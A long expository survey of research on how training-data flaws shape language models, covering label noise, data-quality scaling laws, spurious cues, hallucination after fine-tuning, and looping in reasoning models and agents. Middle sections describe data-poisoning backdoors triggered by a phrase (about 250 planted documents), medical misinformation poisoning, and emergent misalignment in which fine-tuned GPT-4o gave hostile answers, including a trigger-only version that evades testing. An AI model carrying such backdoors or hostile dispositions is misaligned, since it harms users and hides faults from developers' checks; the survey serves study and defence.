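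$$q(x) = (1-e)\,p(x) + \frac{e}{V}$$

The second term is tiny, so the right token loses about a fraction $e$ of its probability, and the loss on clean text rises by at most $-\ln(1-e)$. For $e = 1/2$ this bound is 0.69, and the measured rise was 0.72. The noise therefore seems to have done little damage to what the model learned about language. The model mainly learned to assign half of its probability to random tokens.

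Peng and Jin got similar results in a second set of runs, where they kept the total amount of training fixed, so noisy examples replaced clean ones.

| Share of answers that are random | Loss on clean text | Measured rise | Highest rise the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | | |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

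The gap between the last two columns roughly measures how much less the model learned, partly because it saw fewer clean examples.

If this explanation is right, the quality of the generated text depends heavily on the temperature. Adding the same small amount to every token's probability doesn't change which token is most likely, so at a temperature of zero, the model trained on 50% noise should write almost as well as one trained on clean data. At a temperature of 1, about half the tokens would be random, and the text would be useless. Neither result can be inferred from the loss alone.

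Peng and Jin also trained image generators and image classifiers on wrong labels, and report that the wrong labels harmed the generators far more. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, making half of the labels wrong cut the share of generated images that matched the requested class from 94% to 41%. A classifier trained with the same share of wrong labels still got 85% right, down from 95%. They attribute the difference to the generator receiving less information, since it has to produce a whole image from one label, while a classifier has the whole image to work from and only has to produce a label.

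Part of the contrast comes from how the two systems were scored. A classifier's score depends only on its most likely answer, which random errors rarely change, while a generator's score depends on random draws. A generator that perfectly learned data with half of the labels wrong would draw the wrong class half of the time, which would lower a score of 94% to about 47%. Scoring doesn't explain the whole contrast, since on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the generator's score fell from 65% to 17%, well below half of its original value.

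### Why random errors cancel

Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and a training step moves them in the direction of the summed pushes from a batch. Peng and Jin compared these directions in an untrained GPT-2 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two pushes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.52 between clean examples and almost exactly 0 between corrupted ones.

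When 250 training examples each push the model with strength 1, their combined push is 250 if they all point the same way, but typically only about 16, the square root of 250, if their directions are unrelated. A larger batch therefore favours the clean examples, because their pushes add up while those from random answers largely cancel. With half of the answers random, doubling the batch from four texts to eight raised the ratio of clean signal to noise from 3.0 to 3.8.

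At the highest noise level, training failed with the usual batch size, and Peng and Jin had to make the batches twelve times larger. The claim of robustness at that noise level therefore depends on this adjustment.

### Data quality in a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study of a DeepMind model called Chinchilla. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for data quality:

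$$L(N,D,Q) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on test text, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $Q$ is the quality of the data, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means clean data; in the experiments, it is the share of uncorrupted documents. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Researchers estimate $A$, $B$ and the exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from experiments. A larger $\gamma$ means that poor data quality raises the loss more.

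They trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven quality levels, from 1 down to 0.5. They ran each combination three times, for 63 runs in all. They corrupted a document by swapping half of its tokens for random ones. The best fit had $\beta = 0.396$ and $\gamma = 0.401$. A similar experiment on English-to-German translation, where they blanked out tokens instead of swapping them, gave $\beta = 0.250$ and $\gamma = 0.173$.

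Since $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ equals $(D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, $D$ tokens of quality $Q$ are equivalent to $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$ clean tokens. For next-word prediction, $\gamma/\beta$ is almost exactly 1, so a dataset in which half of the documents are corrupted is equivalent to a clean dataset about half its size. The corrupted documents contributed almost nothing, although half of their tokens were still correct. For translation, a dataset with the same share of corrupted documents is equivalent to a clean one 62% of its size. Subramanyam and colleagues take the low values of $\gamma$ to mean that data loses value more slowly than it loses quality. By this calculation, that holds for translation but not for next-word prediction.

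Useless documents do little harm if there are enough good ones. At 10 billion tokens, the fitted formula predicts that corrupting half of the documents raises the loss by only 0.05, far less than the 0.72 that Peng and Jin measured. This is probably because the model can recognize a corrupted document within a few words, treat it as a different kind of text, and predict clean text as before. GPT-2 had no such warning, because any answer in its training data could be random.

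Both studies used artificial noise and small models. Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size of model for each task, so they could not test the first term of the formula or whether quality matters more for large models.

Real low-quality text rarely consists of random words, so Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, used ordinary web text and web text that a filter had selected for its educational content. After 30,000 training steps, English models with 1.3 billion weights trained on a mixture of the two were 2 to 2.5% less accurate than models trained only on the better text. After 200,000 steps, the gap was within 1%. This fits the idea that poor text mostly wastes training time, which longer training can make up for. But models trained only on the poorer text remained clearly worse, presumably because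 that text contained less of the material the tests covered.

### A few documents that teach a rare pattern

A handful of bad documents can do more than dilute good training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the phrase its trigger.

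The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination of settings. To detect the backdoor, they measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and is high for gibberish. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly damaged.

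The attack's success depended on the number of documents, not their share of the training text. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, although they made up 0.00016% of the text for the largest model and 0.0035%, more than twenty times as much, for the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), where the attack's success still depended on the number of planted examples when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been spread through training.

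They didn't test whether their backdoors survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors can survive it even when all the post-training data is clean, at least in models with up to 4 billion weights.

Poisoning can also teach models false facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into a popular training dataset. Replacing only 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not have detected the damage from those scores. The researchers propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This doesn't require finding the bad training text, but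 it can only catch errors about relationships in the database.

### Why more clean text does not help

A model can tolerate random noise in its training data and still acquire a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, partly because the loss is an average. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million test passages and raises the loss there by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, which nobody would notice, so a model can have an excellent average loss and still fail every time on one rare input.

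The planted documents also all teach the same thing, so their pushes on the weights add up where random errors would cancel. And nothing in the clean text opposes them. A model that simply counted what follows the trigger would estimate the probability of gibberish as

$$P(\text{gibberish} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{n_{\text{planted}}}{n_{\text{planted}} + n_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $n_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, this probability is 1 whether the rest of the dataset has a billion words or a trillion. (A counting model would need only one planted document. A neural network changes its weights in small steps, which is probably why 100 were too few.)

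By the same formula, false medical claims should be harder to plant, because clean text about the same subject contradicts them and grows with the dataset. Success should then depend on the share of statements on that subject that are false. That share may be large for a rare disease even when false statements are a negligible part of the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues used triggers that had no competing clean text, so their result may not extend to false claims about well-covered subjects.

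Peng and Jin's experiments with image labels show how competition works. In one version, each wrong label was a random class, while in the other, every class had one fixed wrong label, so a mislabeled cat would always be called a dog.

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with random wrong labels | Accuracy with one fixed wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
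| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

Consistent errors did little extra harm until they were as common as the right labels. A classifier gives its most likely answer, which depends on which label is most common in the training data. When 33% of cats are labeled "dog", "cat" is still twice as common as "dog". At 50%, the two labels are equally common. When 50% of the labels are wrong at random, half of the cats are still labeled "cat" and under 6% are in each of the nine wrong classes, so "cat" is by far the most common label.

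Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a similar experiment with text. He trained models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign half the probability to the correct solution. He then compared two kinds of wrong solutions, those with random errors and those that all followed one false rule.

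Researchers usually score such experiments by comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one, which is misleading when errors vary. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it seems to strongly prefer the correct one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could generate. For models with 86 million weights trained on random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0%, although it had won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons. In smaller models, the preference disappeared. After introducing this measure, he withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper.

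With one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions had the same length, so the models showed no preference for the truth. He found the same contrast in models with up to 3 billion weights, where the correct share was about 55 to 57% for random errors and 50% for a consistent rule. When the wrong answers looked varied but the model could predict them from one digit of the problem, the correct share fell to about 43 to 45%. A false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem left the correct solution slightly ahead, which he couldn't explain.

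The models' preferences depended much more on how often a rule appeared than on whether it was true. They preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Whether the errors were random or consistent also affected what the models wrote. At a temperature of zero, the 86-million-weight models solved 53% of new problems after training on random errors, but only 36% after training on a consistent false rule.

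The experiments used small models trained mostly on synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. A large model might detect that a false rule conflicts with other things it has learned, which a model trained only on these problems could not do. Still, the experiments give no reason to expect training alone to remove a mistake that many sources repeat in the same form.

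### Cues that pass the test and fail in use

Training data with no errors can still mislead a system. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and pneumonia appears in 90% of those from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B. Each hospital prints its own mark in the corner of its X-rays. A classifier that uses only the lungs is right 85% of the time, and one that uses only the mark is right 90% of the time. If the two clues are otherwise independent, a classifier that uses both is most accurate when it follows the mark wherever they disagree.

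On test images from the same hospitals, the classifier scores 90%. A third hospital then buys it and prints hospital A's mark on every image. Because the classifier relies on the mark, it diagnoses pneumonia in every patient there, while a classifier that used the lungs would still be right 85% of the time. The mark is a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in the training distribution but has nothing to do with the disease.

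X-ray classifiers have relied on such marks in practice, according to a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues that Fokoué (2026) cites in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. Fokoué also describes an experiment in which a language model learned that a surname often went with a certain attribute, and then confidently stated the attribute for people who didn't have it.

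Researchers can plant a cue in the training data to study, in a controlled way, how models come to rely on it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the land birds over land. Models trained in the ordinary way had high average accuracy but did much worse on waterbirds over land. Because the researchers had chosen the backgrounds, they knew which images would expose the problem, whereas with real data someone first has to guess what the cue might be.

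Fokoué argues that a system can work in every environment only if it relies on causes. He proves that a predictor that uses a spurious feature must do badly in at least one environment. But the proof assumes that every non-causal feature changes its meaning in some environment, which is close to assuming the conclusion. One remedy he discusses is to train on data from several hospitals at once and look for features whose relation to the disease is the same in all of them. This can expose the corner mark only if those hospitals use it differently.

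### True facts that are new to the model

Correct examples can do harm in fine-tuning too. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions from memory. They first asked the original model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning examples, all of which had correct answers, while keeping the number of examples fixed.

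The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than those it already knew. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to other questions it had been able to answer before, and these errors rose roughly in line with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of these errors, because by then the model had learned the question format but few of the unknown facts.

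One explanation is that the examples teach a habit as well as facts. When an example's answer is unfamiliar to the model, training rewards the model for stating what amounts to a guess, rather than for reporting something it has already learned. Kang and colleagues found evidence for this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Their models answered unfamiliar questions in the same style as the answers given to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. When those answers expressed uncertainty, the models learned to abstain.

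Later work found that models can apply a new fact to subjects where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained models on odd statements, such as one linking the colour vermilion with joy in an invented place. The models then mentioned vermilion when asked about the colours of unrelated things. The lower the probability a model gave the key word before training, the more the word tended to appear in unrelated answers afterwards.

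These studies concern short fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model on a few thousand more examples after it has already learned most of what it knows. They don't rule out teaching models new facts safely. Models learn new facts throughout pretraining, which presents many of them repeatedly and in different wordings.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

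In a control experiment, the fine-tuning examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the hostility. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original set was that it harmed users without telling them.

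As with the X-rays, the examples fit more than one rule. Both "write insecure code" and "be harmful" would explain all 6,000 answers. A pretrained model's training text includes many malicious characters, so learning the broader rule may require only a small change to its weights. This would explain the result, but the behavioural tests can't confirm it. The model also gave ordinary answers most of the time, so it had not simply replaced one rule with another.

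In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with other narrow examples, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of their models had only half a billion weights. These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on computer code or on one company's model.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that was hostile only when a trigger phrase appeared in the question. A developer who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

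### From planted faults to natural ones

Because researchers know exactly what they changed, these experiments can show that a particular flaw in the data is enough to cause a particular fault, and how much flawed data that takes. They can't show how often the flaw occurs in real datasets, or that it caused a fault found in a finished product. For example, training on insecure code can make a model hostile, but a model found to be hostile may have become so for another reason.

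Planted flaws also tend to be purer than natural ones, which are rarely as random as Peng and Jin's tokens or as uniform as Krestnikov's false rule. A mistake in an encyclopedia may spread to hundreds of other pages, some of which copy it word for word while others reword or correct it. The experiments suggest that such a mistake does more harm when its copies are more uniform and there is less correct text on the subject, but they don't give a threshold. The figure of 250 comes from documents designed to teach one behaviour, linked to a phrase that occurred nowhere else.

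Repairing the suspected flaw in the data and training again gives stronger evidence about a natural fault. Tai and colleagues stopped the copper crashes this way, and Singh used the same method to find that the badly joined episodes in the robot recording were harmless. For a frontier language model, though, repeating pretraining even once without a suspected set of documents would be very expensive, and the developer would need several repeats to rule out chance.

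## Experiments on loops in text and in agents

Language models can also inherit repetition from their training data. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that repetitions in models' output were correlated with repetitions in their training text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) had already drawn wide attention to the problem and showed that low temperatures can make a model's writing generic and repetitive. One early remedy, unlikelihood training, raises the probability of the right word, as ordinary training does, but also lowers the probability of words that would repeat earlier text.

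Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that loops became less severe as models grew and developers used better examples in post-training. Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working often restates facts or goes back to an earlier step, so a loop can start at many points.

### How often reasoning models loop

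Pipis and colleagues tested nine openly available reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. They generated 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and two families show the pattern clearly:

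| Model | Weights | Answers that loop at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models came from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text written by a larger "teacher". A student that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

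Harder problems also produced more loops. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% to the 20 easiest. The exception was the Phi-4 family, which looped more on easy problems. Those models often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text, a loop they could enter only after finding the answer.

At a temperature of zero, the 20 answers to each problem differ only because of rounding, so they add little information and the rates in the table depend mostly on the 60 problems. Still, a gap such as 30% against 4% is unlikely to be chance, and two of the families showed the same pattern on a set of difficult science questions.

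The measured rate of looping also depends on how strictly a loop is defined. Under a looser rule, which counts an answer as a loop if the same ten tokens appear ten times, the rate rises to 84% for the smallest OpenThinker3 model and 49% for the teacher. The researchers read the additional answers flagged by this rule and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

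### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors can cause loops. In the first, the right step is hard to learn and a useless step is easy to learn.

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text continues with the right next step 80% of the time and restates an earlier fact 20% of the time. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the model can't distinguish it from four others that are right in other problems. At best it can spread the 80% evenly over all five, giving each 16%. Restating a fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 20% and becomes the most likely choice, which greedy decoding always picks. Since restating a fact doesn't advance the proof, the model soon faces the same choice again.

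More generally, if the easy step has probability $p$ and the model confuses the right step with others, so that there are $n$ candidates in all, each candidate gets $(1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding gets stuck when

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

In the example, this happens whenever there are more than four candidates. Pipis and colleagues call the mechanism risk aversion, but it results from fitting probabilities to examples that the model can't distinguish, and doesn't require the model to weigh risks.

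The temperature formula shows what happens to this model when the next step is partly random:

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes a wrong step | Takes the right step | Right step after perfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 61% | 15% | 94% |
| 1 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 80% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the right step never has more than a one in six chance at any temperature. If every other choice eventually leads back to the same point, the model needs an average of about six attempts at a temperature of 1, compared with 1.25 for a model that had learned the training text perfectly.

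### A maze with one difficult turn

Labelling every step of a real proof as progress or repetition is hard, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. They adapted it from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, which had shown that language models struggle to learn it. In the task, a start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths run outwards from the hub, one of them ending at the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and the goal, then has to write out a walk. The labels of the points change between examples, so the model can't memorise the route.

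At each point in the training walks, the next move had a 0.7 probability of going towards the goal and a 0.3 probability of jumping back to the start. Most moves towards the goal are easy to learn, because only one connection leads onwards. At the hub, however, the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. If it can't, it gives each path a probability of 0.14, less than half the 0.3 for jumping back.

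The researchers trained a network with 85 million weights on 2 million such walks. At a temperature of zero, it often went back and forth between the start and the hub until it ran out of tokens. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter paths, the network learned the choice at the hub, reached the goal almost every time and stopped looping. This comparison supports the proposed mechanism well, because the easy jump back was equally common in both versions and only the difficulty of the right step differed.

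Raising the temperature shortened the loops on the longer paths but raised accuracy only to about chance. The training walks had included no wrong paths, so the network returned to the same path after every jump back. In another version, the training walks sometimes included wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the network reached the goal in 72% of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always have reached it. The network's walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

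The open reasoning models behaved similarly. They mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than their teacher. A higher temperature can therefore hide a learning error that still makes answers needlessly long.

When Pipis and colleagues first published these maze results, the networks' training had a technical fault. They retrained the networks after a reader pointed it out, which changed some details but not the main conclusions. The fault did not affect the tests of existing models.

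### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. To show this, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect learner would assign each path a probability of 20% at the hub. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, with perhaps 25% for one path and 15% for another.

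Such small errors did harm mainly because they persisted from one visit to the next. The network's most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. At a temperature of zero, the network took its most-used path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. At every higher temperature tested, about 99% of walks reached the goal, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness works well here because the network's probabilities were already nearly right.

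Copying earlier choices can't fully explain the network's persistence. The researchers looked at the path it ranked second, which it never took at a temperature of zero, so it had no earlier choice of that path to copy. The second-ranked path was still the same on 60% of consecutive visits, about three times as often as chance would suggest.

The two mechanisms can also combine, and a version with ten paths shows how a network might come to favour a path that has just failed. The training walks took the right path half of the time and each of four wrong paths 12.5% of the time. They never took the other five. Once the network has tried a wrong path, it can recognise that path in the text so far and give it a probability of 12.5%, as in training. If it can't distinguish the other nine, they share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each, which makes the failed path the most likely choice. In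 the experiment, the network took its most-used path 17 times per walk on average.

Better training examples can prevent this. When the researchers returned to five paths and made the training walks slightly less likely to repeat a path, the network reached the goal in every test at a temperature of zero and never took the same path twice. Training reasoning models on examples of reasoning in which a failed attempt is followed by a new approach might have the same effect, but the study didn't test this.

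### Why loops are hard to leave

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In two looping answers that Pipis and colleagues examined in detail, the probability of the most likely next token was unremarkable when the final loop began, then rose towards 100% as the model repeated itself.

A few repetitive texts in the training data are enough to produce this effect. The researchers replaced about one in a thousand training walks with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the hub. In an ordinary walk, a round trip of this kind has a probability of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, while in a looping walk it is certain. After $k$ round trips, the probability that the walk is one of the looping ones is

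$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.21^k}$$

This is 0.5% after one round trip, 34% after four and 92% after six. A network that has learned the training data well should therefore give a high probability to a long repetition continuing. In the trained network, the probability of another jump back did rise towards 1 as the loop went on. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the looping walks increased the average number of jumps back from the hub from 6 to 34. Pipis and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining text, which occasionally repeats a passage many times, may have the same effect.

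*Circular Reasoning* (2026) looked for the cause inside reasoning models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. In normal text, attention is concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once repetitions fill the recent text, attention to them rises abnormally, and the model assigns a higher probability to repeating them. This is compatible with the explanation from training data, since the network needs an internal mechanism for continuing a repetition. The measurement alone doesn't prove that the extra attention keeps the loop going.

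Repetitive text can trap even a model that rarely loops by itself. Pipis and colleagues took an unfinished answer by the smallest OpenThinker3 model, the student, cut it off just before its final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it. At a temperature of zero, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At 0.7, another language model judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50. But in a second problem, where the student had already gone in circles for a long time, all five of the teacher's continuations at a temperature of zero got stuck too. Two problems are too few to show how often this happens.

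### Agents that repeat an action

An agent can stay stuck in a loop even though it receives the results of its actions as well as its own text. A failed action often changes nothing, so the agent's next input looks much like the last one.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one unnamed model made the same tool call (a command that an agent sends to another program) at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its test samples. A different model repeated itself less obviously, returning to a plan that had already failed. Loops can also form between agents and the people or programs they talk to. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system fell into conversations that kept consuming resources.

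Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that false information can help an agent avoid loops. They used a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, each of which can move only when the others are in certain positions. In a simulated version, OpenAI's GPT-4o received an exact description of the puzzle after each action and solved it in 23% of trials. The researchers then made some reports false at random, stating the opposite of what the action had done. The success rate almost tripled when 40% of the reports were false, but fell again when the share was higher.

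About 80% of the trials with accurate reports contained a repeated sequence of three or more actions, and this share fell by about 26% at the best noise level. Zenkri and Brock suggest that an unsuccessful attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so nothing prompts the model to act differently, and that a false report breaks the repetition. If so, the noise works like a higher temperature, except that the randomness enters through the input. They did not test this explanation separately, and it can't account for the whole improvement. Success rose much more than loops fell, so some trials must have succeeded despite containing a loop.

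Variety may also decline during long tasks. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, gave agents tasks that required dozens or hundreds of tool calls, such as discovering the hidden rules of a grid game. They describe agents that held on to an early assumption and kept exploring within a narrow range of familiar actions, which they call "in-context locking". As evidence, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

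$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. In one model, GLM-4.5, the entropy fell over the course of a task. But this measures the variety of the model's words, not its actions. A model's predictions can also become more certain for a good reason, because it has learned more about the task.

### Loops and forgotten actions

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on loops in agents. It defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one exactly and returns the same result. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, receives a location, and then repeats the search without marking that server as visited, so the search can only return the same location.

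Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls. The agent looped at least once in 29% of runs when it had its full history. Agents on long tasks often have to summarise their history because a model can process only a limited amount of text. The share of runs with loops rose to 57% when Qwen3-8B summarised its history at 4,096 tokens, and to 65% at 2,048 tokens.

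To find out why, the researchers reconstructed 300 summarised histories and made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest tool call and one without it. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since the two versions differed only in that record, deleting it must have caused the additional repeats.

The agent still looped in 29% of runs with nothing deleted, so forgetting is not the only cause. In a quarter of runs with summaries, it repeated a call even though its history still contained that call word for word. Summaries designed to list past actions barely helped, and the agent still looped in 52 to 63% of those runs.

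In all six Qwen3 and Gemini models the researchers compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. For Qwen3-8B, 85% of runs with loops failed, compared with 68% of the others. But a difficult task can cause both the loop and the failure, so this difference doesn't show how much harm the loops do. Training the agent to avoid loops is a better test.

### Remedies for agents

Chen and colleagues built their training data from the agent's own runs. Each training example contained the history before a repeated call, the repeated call as the wrong choice, and the first new action that the agent later took as the right one. Training then raised the probability of the right choice relative to the wrong one. This requires no human labels, since a program can detect an exact repeat. They compared the method with several others on 300 new tasks:

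| Method for Qwen3-8B | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no remedy | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summaries, no remedy | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summaries, with exact repeats blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Summaries, with a prompt to reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Summaries, after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeats | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| Summaries, after training on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% |
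| The same, with loops from other kinds of task added | 10.1% | 30.3% |

After training on its own loops, the agent almost stopped repeating itself but solved hardly any more tasks. If loops had caused the whole difference between the failure rates of 85% and 68%, its success rate should have risen to about 31%. This model seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't solve the tasks. After the same training, the larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, each solved about 7 percentage points more tasks. Loops may do more harm to a model that could otherwise have finished the task.

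Part of the fall in the loop rate may also come from shorter runs, which have fewer opportunities for repetition. Before training, repeats made up about 4 of the 15 steps in an average run. Training cut the average run to fewer than 5 steps, so the agent also dropped many steps that were not repeats.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for any action that produced an observation the agent had already received. The penalty was one fortieth of the reward for success. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, impossible actions generally produce the same message, so after the first one the agent loses reward for each further impossible action, even if it tries a different one.

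Their agent repeated itself in 11.5% of its steps in ALFWorld, compared with 45.3% for an agent trained by another recent method. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were closer, at 40.8% and 43.3%. Since the two agents differed in more than the penalty, Dupty and colleagues also trained two ALFWorld agents that were identical apart from it. After 100 training steps, repeated observations made up 37% of steps with the penalty and 59% without it. The agent with the penalty also found the object it was looking for in 88% of tasks, compared with 77% for the agent without it.

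The penalty applies to useful repeats, such as checking whether a slow task has finished, as well as useless ones. The tasks in this study gave agents little reason to check anything twice, so an agent trained this way might do worse in environments that change on their own.

Other remedies leave the model unchanged. Luo and colleagues cleared the agent's history when it became too long and had the agent continue from its own notes. They report that this worked better than allowing more steps. Clearing the history can remove the repetitive text that keeps a loop going, but it could also cause more loops, given what Chen and colleagues found. The result probably depends on whether the notes record what the agent has already tried.

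Developers can also limit the number of turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes such limits in widely used agent software and warns that a program with no effective limit may never stop. A limit ends the loop and caps the cost, but it leaves the task unfinished. When a program blocked repeated calls, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

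### Small models and frontier models

Much of this evidence comes from small open models. Dupty and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, and they caution that larger ones may fail less often in these ways. The reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion weights, and within each family the larger models looped less. Their maze experiments used a much smaller network, which makes the mechanisms easy to isolate but gives little evidence of how often they operate in a large model. Zenkri and Brock used commercial models, but they note that these are no longer state of the art.

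Of these experiments, only Chen and colleagues' measured loops in a leading 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the model had to summarise its history, 48% of the runs with loops failed, compared with 12% of those without. The researchers did not train this model to avoid loops, so it isn't clear whether the loops caused the additional failures.

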